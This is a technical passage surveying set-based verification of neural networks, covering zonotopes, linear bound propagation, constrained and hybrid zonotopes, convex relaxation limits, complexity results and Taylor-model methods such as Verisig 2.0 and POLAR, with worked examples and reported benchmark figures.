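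This choice keeps the neuron's output range at exactly [f(l), f(u)]. Singh and colleagues prove that the resulting parallelogram has the smallest area of any that keeps this range, though parallelograms that extend beyond the range can have a much smaller area. For tanh, *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the slope of the chord from (l, f(l)) to (u, f(u)).

For a sigmoid with inputs between −2 and 2, the two choices compare as follows:

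| Slope | λ | Error | Output range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller end slope | 0.105 | ±0.171 | [0.119, 0.881] |
| Chord | 0.190 | ±0.041 | [0.078, 0.922] |

The chord cuts the error to about a quarter, so more of the output still depends on the old factors, but it makes the output range about 11% wider. The chord is probably better if later layers make these factors cancel, while the end slope is better if only the neuron's own range matters.

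The chord takes a little more work because its largest errors lie inside the interval, at points where the sigmoid has the same slope as the chord. *PaRoT* (2020), a framework for training robust networks, finds these points by solving a quadratic equation in e⁻ᵗ.

### What each layer costs

Every unstable ReLU adds one generator. A sigmoid or tanh neuron adds one whenever its input can vary, because neither function is linear on any interval.

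Suppose the input set has d generators, and each hidden layer has n neurons, of which k are unstable. After i hidden layers, the zonotope has d input generators and ik error generators. The next weight matrix has n² entries, so multiplying every generator by it takes n²(d + ik) multiplications, compared with about 2n² for interval bound propagation. Over L layers, the multiplications for the error generators add up to roughly n²kL²/2, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples them.

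The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so by the sixth layer of 50 neurons the zonotope may have 255 generators. The matrix product then takes 637,500 multiplications instead of 5,000, which is still very little work for a modern computer. Image inputs take more computation because each pixel that can change adds a generator.

Run time also depends on the size of the input set. Singh and colleagues found that it rose with the allowed change per pixel for ReLU networks, because more neurons became unstable. It barely changed for sigmoid and tanh networks, where nearly every neuron adds a generator anyway.

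Because each new error generator lies along an axis, a verifier can store the errors of the latest layer as a vector with one entry per neuron. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) does this and turns the entries back into ordinary generators before the next affine map. When there are too many generators, order reduction replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer.

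### From affine arithmetic to DeepZ

Affine arithmetic, which computes with linear expressions in shared factors, predates neural network verification. Singh and colleagues trace the zonotope method to Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, who published it in 2009 for analysing computer programs.

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to neural networks. To handle a ReLU, its analyser cuts the zonotope into a part where the neuron's input is negative and a part where it is not. It sets the neuron's coordinate to zero in the negative part, then encloses both parts in a new zonotope. Neither the parts nor their union need be zonotopes, so cutting and rejoining can both add excess.

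The main test used images in which every pixel brighter than 1 − δ could take any value up to 1. Ten images and six values of δ gave 60 properties for each dataset. On networks with nine layers of 200 neurons, boxes proved 11 of the 60 properties for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and zonotopes proved 43. For CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, boxes proved 25 and zonotopes proved 35. General polyhedra are more precise than zonotopes, but took several days even on the smallest networks.

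Gehr and colleagues also let the analyser keep up to 64 zonotopes instead of merging them into one. This raised the number of MNIST properties proved from 43 to 45. Reluplex, a complete solver and the leading verifier of the time, proved none of the 60 properties within an hour each, though it found counterexamples to some. *AI2* also handled convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons, which earlier sound analysers could not.

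The fast gradient sign method, a well-known attack on image classifiers, changes all pixels together along one fixed vector. The possible images form a line segment, which a zonotope represents exactly with one generator, while a box would let every pixel change independently. In another experiment, Gehr and colleagues used zonotopes to measure how far along this segment they could prove that the label stays the same. The average over 20 images was 0.026 for an ordinary network and 0.209 for one trained against a stronger attack.

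DeepZ, the verifier of Singh and colleagues, replaced the cutting and rejoining with the parallelogram formulas. On a network with 610 hidden neurons, it was faster and much more precise than *AI2*. On the largest network, with 88,500 hidden neurons, it proved 97% of the robustness properties when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, taking 133 seconds on average. That network was trained with DiffAI, a method that makes networks easier to verify. On another DiffAI network, with 34,688 neurons, the share of properties it proved fell from 97% to 37% as the allowed change grew from 0.1 to 0.3.

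DeepZ also accounts for its own rounding errors. It stores each coefficient as a small interval, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, and adds terms to cover differences caused by the order of addition.

### Two linear bounds instead of a set

On the network with 610 neurons, DeepZ was exactly as precise as Fast-Lin, a method that propagates linear bounds, and up to 2.5 times as fast. The equal precision makes sense because Fast-Lin also encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines.

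CROWN and DeepPoly do not require the lines to be parallel. Singh, Gehr, Püschel and Vechev introduced DeepPoly in *An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019). For an unstable ReLU, the best upper line still passes through (l, 0) and (u, u), but any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. Later versions of CROWN choose this slope by gradient descent.

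To bound an output, the verifier starts from its linear expression in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with its upper line if the coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative, and repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs are left. In the small network, the upper lines are h₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and h₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding them gives

y₁ = h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

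With a slope of 0, the lower lines give h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ 0, so y₁ ≥ 0. The resulting range for y₁ is [0, 3], which combines the tighter bound from the box with the tighter bound from the zonotope. The bound h₂ ≥ 0 also implies that y₂ ≤ y₁ + 1, so the method proves both claims in the table without intersecting any sets.

A zonotope cannot use two lines with different slopes, as linear bound propagation can, because it has a single coefficient for each factor and its error term is equally wide everywhere. In return, it provides an explicit set. Linear bound propagation gives only one bound per direction, and the verifier has to repeat the substitution for each new direction. Bounds along the four axis directions and the four diagonals of the output plane enclose the triangle in a pentagon of area 7, which is also the intersection of the two zonotopes. In a control loop, someone has to choose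 these directions before the next step can begin, whereas a zonotope can be used directly.

Bounding all n neurons of layer i by substituting back through every earlier layer takes about n³i multiplications. A zonotope takes the same order of work in the worst case, when all the neurons are unstable, and less when most are stable.

### Tracking the difference between two runs

Shared factors are also useful for comparing networks. Engineers often prune a trained network, removing weights to make it smaller, and then want to prove that the new network behaves like the old one. Enclosing each network separately works poorly, because each enclosure has its own errors. For two identical copies of the small network, subtracting one zonotope for y₁ from the other leaves the four unrelated error terms ½β₁, ½β₂, ½β₁′ and ½β₂′. The computed bounds on the difference are then −2 and 2, although the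 true difference is always 0.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, therefore propagate a third zonotope, which encloses the difference itself. If x and y are the values in the two networks and Δ = x − y, an affine layer changes the difference to

W₁x + b₁ − (W₂y + b₂) = W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂)

Δ starts at 0 because both networks receive the same input. It stays 0 if the networks are identical, and if they are only similar, the second term is small because their weights nearly match. At a ReLU, the method encloses ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − Δ), which is never larger in magnitude than Δ.

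Teuber and colleagues tested their tool, VeryDiff, on pruned networks that classify particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In proving that the outputs differ by at most a given amount, VeryDiff had a median speedup of more than 300-fold over α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. But tracking the difference did not help to prove that two networks always assign the same label, and they argue that no other shape would help either. They propose a weaker property that depends on a network's confidence in its label. VeryDiff certified 4.3 times as many cases of this property as α,β-CROWN.

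Athavale and colleagues apply the idea to a single network with two different inputs. They want to prove that any two inputs in a large region get the same label if they are within ε of each other. No useful classifier can satisfy this at the border between two labels, so the requirement covers only pairs in which the network is confident about at least one input.

The difficulty lies in how to write down the pair. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1. If x and y share one factor, their difference is always 0, and the proof misses every pair of different inputs. With separate factors, x and y can be as far as 1 apart. If y equals x plus an extra generator of length 0.1, then y runs from −0.1 to 1.1 and leaves the region. Athavale and colleagues use one shared factor and two private ones, where c is the centre of the interval and r its radius:

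x = c + (r − ε/2)α + (ε/2)β

y = c + (r − ε/2)α + (ε/2)γ

The shared factor α moves the pair through the region, and β and γ move the two inputs apart. Their difference is (ε/2)(β − γ), which ranges from −ε to ε. A computer-checked proof confirms that these expressions cover exactly the right pairs.

Earlier work on this property had tested networks with at most 15 ReLUs. The new tool, TwoSafe, verified a network with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs in 2.5 seconds, for ε = 0.01 and a confidence above 0.99. An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs was harder, even with ε = 0.001. The proof took 182 seconds for a confidence above 0.99 and 6,742 seconds for 0.7, and TwoSafe timed out after two hours for 0.6. The ACAS Xu result may also be vacuous, because Athavale and colleagues found no input in the region on which the network reaches the required confidence.

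Wu and colleagues use zonotopes during operation to control a quadrotor that carries a hanging load through a gate. The sensors give only approximate values for the 16 state variables. At every control step, the controller encloses the possible states in a zonotope and propagates it through a tanh network that compresses each state to eight numbers. It then uses the support function formula to compute the worst case of each of three linear safety conditions. The quadrotor passed through the gate without a collision in all five trials, compared with one in five when the controller checked only the estimated state and two in five with a fixed safety margin.

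A fixed margin does badly because the distance from a zonotope's centre to its worst point depends on the direction. In these trials, the gap between the two evaluations varied by up to a factor of 12 between conditions. The zonotope covers every state that the sensor errors allow, but the controller also relies on a linear model of how the eight numbers change over time. That model is still too inaccurate for a formal proof that the quadrotor itself is safe.

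## How tight can a convex shape be?

A zonotope is always symmetric, so it can never match the triangle that the small network outputs. Linear constraints on the factors remove this limit. A constrained zonotope has a centre, generators and factors like any other zonotope, but the factors must also satisfy a list of linear equations:

{ c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p, where each αᵢ lies between −1 and 1 and Aα = b }

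For example, the slope-0 zonotope around the small network's image was a diamond with centre (2, 0) and generators (1, 1) and (1, −1). Give it a third factor, whose generator is zero, and the equation

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = −1

α₃ is at least −1, so α₁ + α₂ is at most 0 and y₁ = 2 + α₁ + α₂ is at most 2. The equation cuts the diamond in half, leaving the exact triangle.

Constrained zonotopes can describe every convex polytope. *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) lists exact formulas for the operations a verifier needs. An affine map changes the centre and the generators but not the equations. Minkowski sums and intersections keep the equations of both sets, and an intersection also adds equations that require the point from one set to equal the point from the other.

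Star sets, the main shape in the verification tool *NNV* (2020), have a centre and a list of vectors whose multipliers must satisfy linear inequalities. Constrained zonotopes are a special case.

### The triangle relaxation

Let t be the input of an unstable ReLU neuron, with range [l, u], and h its output. The triangle relaxation consists of three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ t, h ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

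This triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph over [l, u], so no convex region that contains the graph can be smaller.

A star set stores the triangle directly, with h as a new variable and the three inequalities as constraints. A constrained zonotope allows only equations as constraints, so each inequality needs an extra factor as a slack variable. Zhang and Xu therefore add four factors and three equations for every unstable neuron. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, this would add 1,200 factors and 900 equations, compared with 300 new generators for a zonotope.

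In the small network, the upper inequalities are the same as the upper lines in CROWN and DeepPoly, so again h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The hidden set is the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] without the corner beyond the line h₁ + h₂ = 3, so its area is 3.5. The output weights double all areas, so the output set has area 7, half that of the zonotope with slope ½, which has area 14. Linear bounds in eight directions gave the same pentagon, but here there was no need to choose directions.

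Each bound on a constrained zonotope requires solving a linear program, so finding the range of a single neuron takes two. An ordinary zonotope has a direct formula for its support function because its factors vary independently. In a constrained zonotope, equations tie the factors together, so finding the best combination requires optimisation.

A constrained zonotope can take much longer to draw than an ordinary zonotope. Koeln, Bird and colleagues (2023) used the MATLAB toolbox *zonoLAB* to draw a three-dimensional zonotope with 200 generators and 39,800 faces in about one second. A constrained zonotope with 50 generators, 26 equations and 7,762 faces took about a minute and required solving 15,432 linear programs.

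### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

Interval bound propagation, DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly enclose the graph of each activation separately in a convex region. For ReLU, the triangle lies inside all of these regions, so a linear program that uses the triangle for every neuron gives bounds at least as tight as those from any of these methods.

Salman, Yang and colleagues proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that a seemingly different family of verifiers has the same limit. These verifiers keep the activations unchanged but replace the equations between layers with penalties for violating them. Even with the best possible penalties, the bound equals that of the best neuron-by-neuron relaxation.

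To find out how much this limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs for every neuron on a cluster of 1,000 machines. Their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time in total. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under at least one change of up to ε per pixel. An exact solver computed the true values, with a time limit of one hour per image. Where it ran out of time, the table gives a range.

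| Training method | ε | True robust error | Bound from triangles | Bound from a faster method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20–49% | 66% | 76% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 16–34% | 62% | 71% |
| With a convex relaxation | 0.1 | 14% | 17% | 18% |

The best possible neuron-by-neuron relaxation closes only a small part of the gap for the first two networks, while the network trained with a relaxation has only a small gap to begin with. The barrier therefore matters most for networks that were not designed with verification in mind.

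### Relaxing neurons together

One cause of the looseness, according to Salman and colleagues, is that each activation is relaxed over a box of possible inputs, which ignores the dependence between neurons in the same layer. In the small network, the possible pairs of t₁ = x₁ + x₂ and t₂ = x₁ − x₂ form the diamond |t₁| + |t₂| ≤ 2, and on that diamond

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + ½(t₁ + t₂) = 1 + x₁

The two sides are equal at the four corners of the diamond. The left side is convex and the right side is linear, so the inequality holds throughout the diamond. The separate triangles gave only the bound 2 + x₁. With the joint inequality, y₁ is at most 2, and the enclosure shrinks from the pentagon of area 7 to the exact triangle.

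For a whole layer, the tightest convex relaxation is the convex hull of all pairs of inputs and outputs, but the time to compute it grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, compute joint inequalities for many small, overlapping groups of neurons instead, typically three to five at a time. Their method works as follows:

1. It encloses the inputs of each group in a polytope that bounds every input and every sum or difference of inputs. A group of k neurons needs 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, or 26 for three neurons. For the two neurons above, the eight inequalities describe the diamond exactly.
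2. It cuts this polytope wherever an input changes sign, so that every ReLU is linear on each piece.
3. It merges the pieces, together with their outputs, into one convex region. An approximate algorithm does this in polynomial time, whereas computing exact hulls takes exponential time in general.
4. It adds the inequalities from all the groups to a linear program.

The method also works for sigmoid and tanh, with different cuts. *PRIMA* proved robustness for up to 14% more images than earlier verifiers on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks.

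Another way past the barrier is to keep relaxing each neuron separately, but over all its inputs instead of only their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops this approach, which is enough for the small network. Since x₁ ≤ 1, the first neuron satisfies h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and the second satisfies h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding these gives y₁ ≤ 2 without treating the two neurons jointly. The triangle relaxation misses both inequalities because it bounds each neuron using only its weighted sum, t₁ or t₂, which doesn't determine x₂.

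### Which functions can a relaxation bound exactly?

A verifier might find tighter bounds on a different network that computes the same function. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader and colleagues call a relaxation precise for a network if it gives the true minimum and maximum output on every input box. They ask which functions can be computed by some network for which the relaxation is precise.

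For functions of one variable, the triangle relaxation improves on intervals. Every convex piecewise linear function has a network for which the triangle relaxation is precise, and so does every monotone one. In the earlier example with points at −2, 0 and 2, no single network allows intervals to prove the three labels for every radius below 1. With triangles, the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is enough for all of these radii, because the upper bounds on the two ReLUs add up to ε on [−ε, ε]. Baader and colleagues left open whether every piecewise linear function of one variable has a network for which the triangle is precise. Relaxing all neurons of a layer jointly is precise for some network of each such function, and a single hidden layer is enough.

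With two variables, the triangle fails on a very simple function, the larger of x and y. The obvious network is y + ReLU(x − y). On the unit square, x − y lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle gives

y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ y + ½(x − y) + ½ = ½(x + y) + ½

The right side reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved that no other finite ReLU network for the same function avoids this problem. Any such network has a point on the line x = y near which each ReLU either switches exactly on that line or does not switch. Near that point, the network can be replaced by the obvious one, which is not precise, without loosening the triangle's bounds.

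*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a joint relaxation handles this function. It relates the ReLU to both values in its layer, x − y and y, which gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so the output is at most 1. An earlier method grouped only unstable neurons, which would not help here because the network has just one.

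Joint relaxations still have a limit of their own. Mao and colleagues consider the tightest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which takes the exact convex hull of each layer's inputs and outputs, whatever the cost. Their example has inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons:

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5), u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The later layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The possible pairs (u₁, u₂) form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes along the axes that end at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The smallest output on this set is 1. But the point (1, 1) is halfway between the tips of the spikes, so every convex set that contains the pairs also contains (1, 1), where the output is 0. The later layers cannot remove this point, so the computed lower bound is at most 0.

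Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues prove that such networks exist for every error size and every convex polytope of inputs that contains more than one point. Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not prevent this if the group covers only a fixed fraction of the network, even 99%, because we can add layers that pass their values on unchanged until no group includes both the spikes and the layers that compute the output. The same limit holds for sigmoid and tanh.

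Mao and colleagues also prove that for any network and any convex polytope of inputs, another network computes the same function on that polytope and has exact bounds under the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation. This result is not directly comparable with the one for single-neuron relaxations, although they present the two as a sharp contrast. Their network may depend on the input set, whereas Baader and colleagues require a single network to have exact bounds on every box. The proof adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, so building the network requires knowing those values in advance. With the same clipping, even interval bound propagation would return exact bounds. The function max(x, y) is better evidence for joint relaxations, because they give exact bounds on every box for a single network that computes it.

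### Exact sets

To remove the excess on a given network, a verifier must stop describing the outputs with one convex set. The direct way is to split at every unstable neuron. Zhang and Xu do this by adapting an algorithm for star sets. They cut the set where the neuron's input changes sign, as *AI2* does, but keep the two parts separate. Each part is again a constrained zonotope, so the description stays exact. For the small network, this produces the four pieces found by hand at the start.

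A hybrid zonotope stores all the pieces in one object. Besides the usual factors, it has binary factors, which can only be −1 or 1. Fixing the values of the binary factors gives a constrained zonotope, possibly empty, so a hybrid zonotope with m binary factors is a union of up to 2ᵐ constrained zonotopes.

In *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) build the graph of a ReLU over [−a, a] by intersecting two parallelograms. The first has corners (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a), and two of its neighbouring edges form the graph. The second is a copy that a binary factor shifts to one side or the other, so that it touches the first along exactly one of these edges. The intersection is the flat half of the graph for one value of the factor and the sloping half for the other.

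Each neuron needs four continuous factors, one binary factor and three equations, one of which connects it to the previous layer. The size of the description grows only linearly with the number of neurons. The description is exact as long as *a* is at least as large as any input a neuron can receive. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) also requires this condition.

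The difficulty comes when a verifier uses the set, because finding the largest output in some direction now requires solving a mixed-integer linear program. In the worst case, the solver has to search through all combinations of the binary factors. Most combinations are usually impossible, but the solver has to find out which. In a 40-neuron network that Ortiz and colleagues tested, only 829 of the 2⁴⁰ combinations, about a trillion, satisfied the equations. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verifier that offers hybrid zonotopes, the method works only for small networks so far.

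Exact bounds can also prove that a network misclassifies some inputs. Ortiz and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden neurons to tell handwritten ones from sevens, with 99.5% accuracy on test images. They computed its output range on boxes around the average image of each digit. Boxes that extended about 0.3 standard deviations in each pixel already contained misclassified images. A looser shape could have given the same output range even if the network had classified every image in those boxes correctly.

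Hybrid zonotopes also give convex sets if their binary factors may take any value between −1 and 1. For a single ReLU, the shifted parallelograms then fill out a hexagon, whose intersection with the original parallelogram is exactly the triangle relaxation over [−a, a]. For a whole network, this relaxation generally gives a set larger than the convex hull. *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) rewrites the hybrid zonotope so that the relaxation is exactly the hull, but the new description needs many more factors and equations. Its example is a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons that scores locations on a map. The hull of the locations flagged as obstacles takes 2,047 factors and 1,792 equations, whereas the construction of Ortiz and colleagues describes the network itself with about 80 continuous and 20 binary factors.

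### How hard is the exact answer?

Verification is NP-complete in general, but one might hope that networks with few inputs are easier. Froese and colleagues showed that this hope is mostly unfounded, using a link between networks and zonotopes. Take a network with one hidden layer and no biases:

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(a_p·x) − ReLU(b₁·x) − … − ReLU(b_q·x)

The positive terms add up to the support function, in the direction x, of the zonotope whose generators are the segments from 0 to each aᵢ. The negative terms subtract the support function of the zonotope built in the same way from the vectors bⱼ. So f is positive somewhere exactly when the first zonotope extends further than the second in some direction, that is, when the second does not contain the first.

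Froese and colleagues proved that both questions, whether f is ever positive and whether one zonotope contains another, are hard even when the dimension d is small. Under standard complexity assumptions, no algorithm can solve them in time bounded by a function of d times a polynomial in the size of the problem, so the exponent on the number of neurons has to grow with d. Deeper networks are harder still. Listing all the linear pieces of a network with L hidden layers of n neurons each takes time of the order of n^(Ld), and a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, implies that this method is essentially the best possible. For an ACAS Xu network, n^(Ld) is about 10⁵¹.

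The containment result matters for verifying control loops, which may involve checking that the states reached after some steps lie inside an earlier set. This check takes one support function value per inequality if the earlier set is a polytope given by inequalities, but there is probably no efficient exact test if it is a zonotope given by its generators.

These results apply to every shape, convex or not. A verifier that could build and query a shape in polynomial time, and get exact answers for every network, would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Allowing a fixed relative error does not help, because approximating the maximum within any factor is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, any shape that can always be built and queried in polynomial time must therefore be very loose for some networks.

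But the networks people want to verify may not be among the worst cases. For the MNIST network trained with a convex relaxation, Salman and colleagues' exact solver settled every test image within its one-hour limit.

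## When do Taylor models stay tight?

Boxes, zonotopes and constrained zonotopes all have flat sides, but a sigmoid or tanh network usually turns a box of inputs into a curved region. A Taylor model can follow the curve. For a function f and an input box D, it consists of a polynomial p in the input variables and an interval I, the remainder, such that

f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in D

The condition applies to each input separately, so the Taylor model also bounds the output at any single x. This is useful in a control loop, where every later state depends on the initial one. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes such functional enclosures from enclosures that only bound the range.

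*Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) credits the idea to Lanford, who used it around 1980 in a computer-assisted proof. Martin Berz and his group popularized it from 1996 under the name Taylor models and applied it to celestial mechanics.

### Where the remainder grows

To add two Taylor models, a verifier adds their polynomials and their remainders. Terms in the same variable can cancel, as shared factors do in a zonotope. Multiplication is harder because the product of two polynomials of degree k can have degree 2k. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, use the rule

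(p, I) × (q, J) = (pq − r, I·B(q) + B(p)·J + I·J + B(r))

Here r contains the terms of degree above k, and B(·) is an interval that contains a polynomial's range over D.

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and we multiply two Taylor models that are both x ± 0.1. At degree 2, the product is x² ± 0.21. At degree 1, the x² term has to go into the remainder, which becomes [−0.21, 1.21], and the model loses the product's dependence on x.

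To pass a Taylor model (p, I) through a sigmoid σ, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Verisig 2.0*, first compute an interval that contains all the neuron's inputs. They expand σ in a Taylor series around the midpoint a of this interval and use Taylor's theorem to find an interval E that contains the error. Then they substitute p + I into the series. At degree 2, before truncation, the new remainder is

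σ′(a)·I + ½σ″(a)·(2·B(p − a)·I + I²) + E

The factor B(p − a) is a major source of growth because it replaces the whole polynomial by an interval.

The affine steps also widen the remainder. If a neuron sums 20 inputs with weights of size 1, its remainder can be 20 times as wide as that of each input. The slope of a sigmoid is at most ¼, so even without the other terms, the layer may multiply the remainder's width by 5, and four such layers may multiply it by 625. Once the remainder makes up most of the set, the method is little better than interval arithmetic.

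Taylor models can also enclose the motion of a system between two control instants. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) describes the usual method, which cuts time into short steps and finds a Taylor model for each. To check a proposed model, the verifier substitutes it into the differential equation and integrates. If the result lies inside the proposed model, so does the true solution.

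In the earlier example, x changes at the rate −x and starts at some x₀ between −1 and 1. For a step of length 0.1, the proposed Taylor model is x₀(1 − t + t²/2) with remainder ±e. Integrating gives the same polynomial minus x₀t³/6, with a remainder of at most ±0.1e. The cubic term is at most 0.00017 in size, so the check succeeds if 0.00017 + 0.1e ≤ e, which holds for e = 0.0002. After ten steps, the bounds on x are about ±0.37, whereas interval arithmetic with many small steps gave ±2.72.

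### ReLU and Bernstein polynomials

A Taylor polynomial matches a function's derivatives at one point, so ReLU has no Taylor polynomial at 0, where it isn't differentiable. Around any positive number, ReLU's Taylor polynomial is t, whatever the degree, which is wrong by 1 at t = −1. Taylor's theorem gives no error bound on an interval with 0 inside it, because the theorem requires derivatives over the whole interval. Verisig 2.0 therefore supports only smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh.

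POLAR, the tool of Huang and colleagues, can use Bernstein polynomials instead, which need only the values of the function at evenly spaced points. On an interval [l, u], the Bernstein polynomial of degree k is

p(t) = Σ f(l + i(u − l)/k) · C(k, i) · sⁱ(1 − s)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, with s = (t − l)/(u − l)

where the sum runs over i from 0 to k. The weights are the probabilities of i successes in k trials with success rate s, so p(t) is an average of f in which points near t count most.

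Earlier tools fitted one polynomial to the whole network, which required sampling the entire input space and limited them to a few input dimensions. POLAR instead fits a separate one-variable polynomial to each neuron's activation function.

For a general activation, POLAR bounds the error by sampling. It divides the interval [l, u] into m equal cells, measures the error at the centre of each cell, and adds L(u − l)/m to the largest error, where L is the activation's steepest slope. The added term covers the error between samples. For a sigmoid on [−4, 4] this term is 2/m, so even 1,000 samples still add 0.002 to the bound.

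ReLU has a simpler and tighter bound. Because ReLU is convex, its Bernstein polynomial never falls below it, and the gap between them is largest at t = 0, where it equals p(0). Moving the polynomial down by half of this gap gives

ReLU(t) ∈ p(t) − ½p(0) + [−½p(0), ½p(0)]

At degree 1, this is exactly the parallelogram that DeepZ uses for zonotopes. At degree 2, the polynomial for the interval [−2, 2] is (t + 2)²/8. Its value at 0 is ½, so the error is ±¼ instead of ±½. Because of the corner, higher degrees reduce the error slowly, to about ±0.19 at degree 4 and ±0.10 at degree 16.

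With degree 2, the outputs of the small network are

y₁ = x₁ + ¼(x₁² + x₂²) + ½ ± ½

y₂ = x₂ + ½x₁x₂ ± ½

The range of y₁ is [−0.75, 2.5], compared with [−1, 3] for the zonotope with slope ½. The range of y₂ is [−2, 2], which is exact. The set has an area of about 10.5, compared with 14 for the zonotope. It proves that y₁ ≤ 3 but not that y₂ ≤ y₁ + 1, because y₂ − y₁ can reach 1.5 within the set.

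These ranges also depend on how the verifier bounds the polynomial. If it bounds x₁ and x₁² separately, the lower bound on y₁ falls from −0.75 to −1. Neumaier points out that a Taylor model only replaces the problem of bounding a function with the problem of bounding a polynomial.

For smooth activations, POLAR computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder after substitution. The polynomial's own approximation error does not reliably predict this remainder. Huang and colleagues give two cubic polynomials for the sigmoid, one with little more than half the error of the other. The more accurate one leaves the wider remainder because its larger cubic coefficient amplifies the uncertainty already in the neuron's input.

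### Keeping remainders small

Preconditioning, the main technique in Verisig 2.0, reduces the loss from the factor B(p − a). A thin set along a diagonal fills very little of an axis-aligned box but most of a box rotated to align with it. To find the rotation, Ivanov and colleagues scale the variables to [−1, 1] and collect the linear coefficients of the Taylor models in a matrix M. They factor M as QR, where Q is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and R is upper triangular. The tool expands the activations in the coordinates given by Q, then substitutes the rest of the model. It repeats this at every layer.

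If the remainder still becomes too large, Verisig 2.0 applies shrink wrapping. It replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no remainder, in this case a box with one new variable per coordinate. The polynomial then represents the whole set again. But the new variables are independent, so the replacement discards the dependence between coordinates, and shrink wrapping too often adds error. Verisig 2.0 does it only when the remainder is wider than 0.000001 and makes up more than 1% of the total range.

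Verisig 2.0 proved 16 of 17 control properties, while its predecessor, Verisig, proved 11. Both tools push Taylor models through the network, so most of the improvement probably comes from these two techniques. Even with them, Verisig 2.0's remainders reached 10¹⁵ at the fourth control step when Huang and colleagues tried it on a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

POLAR uses symbolic remainders, which prevent the wrapping effect in the affine part of the computation. Suppose a remainder I passes through linear maps A₁, A₂ and A₃. Ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic encloses the result in a new box after each map. POLAR stores I and the product A₃A₂A₁, and computes an interval only at the end. A matrix applied to a box gives a zonotope, so POLAR treats these errors much as DeepZ does.

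In the small network, the two hidden errors of ±¼ form a square, which the output weights turn into a diamond of area ½. Ordinary arithmetic encloses this diamond in a box of area 1, which is the source of the ±½ in both outputs. Keeping the diamond instead reduces the area of the whole enclosure from 10.5 to 8.5 and lowers the bound on y₂ − y₁ to 1, which proves the second claim.

Symbolic remainders help only with the linear terms of each activation polynomial. For the higher powers, POLAR still has to turn the stored remainder into an interval. Symbolic remainders also make the amount of computation grow with the square of the number of layers, because POLAR has to update the matrices of all earlier remainders at each layer.

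Huang and colleagues measured the effect of both techniques on the quadrotor. The table gives the width of the remainder for one state variable after 50 control steps. "Failed" means the enclosure grew too large before the end.

| Radius of initial set | Degree | Taylor only | With symbolic remainders | With Bernstein option | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | failed | 0.0023 | 0.010 | 0.0011 |
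| 0.1 | 3 | 0.0018 | 0.00022 | 0.0017 | 0.00022 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.0090 | 0.0019 | 0.0078 | 0.0016 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.0050 | 0.00092 | 0.0047 | 0.00081 |
| 0.4 | 4 | failed | failed | failed | 0.037 |

In the cases where plain Taylor arithmetic finished, symbolic remainders made the result 5 to 8 times as tight, while the Bernstein option alone tightened it by at most 13%. But for the largest initial set, POLAR needed both to finish, although it chose the Bernstein polynomial for only 3% of the neurons. The size of the initial set matters more than either technique. With both at degree 4, doubling the radius from 0.2 to 0.4 made the remainder 46 times as wide.

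### What a higher degree costs

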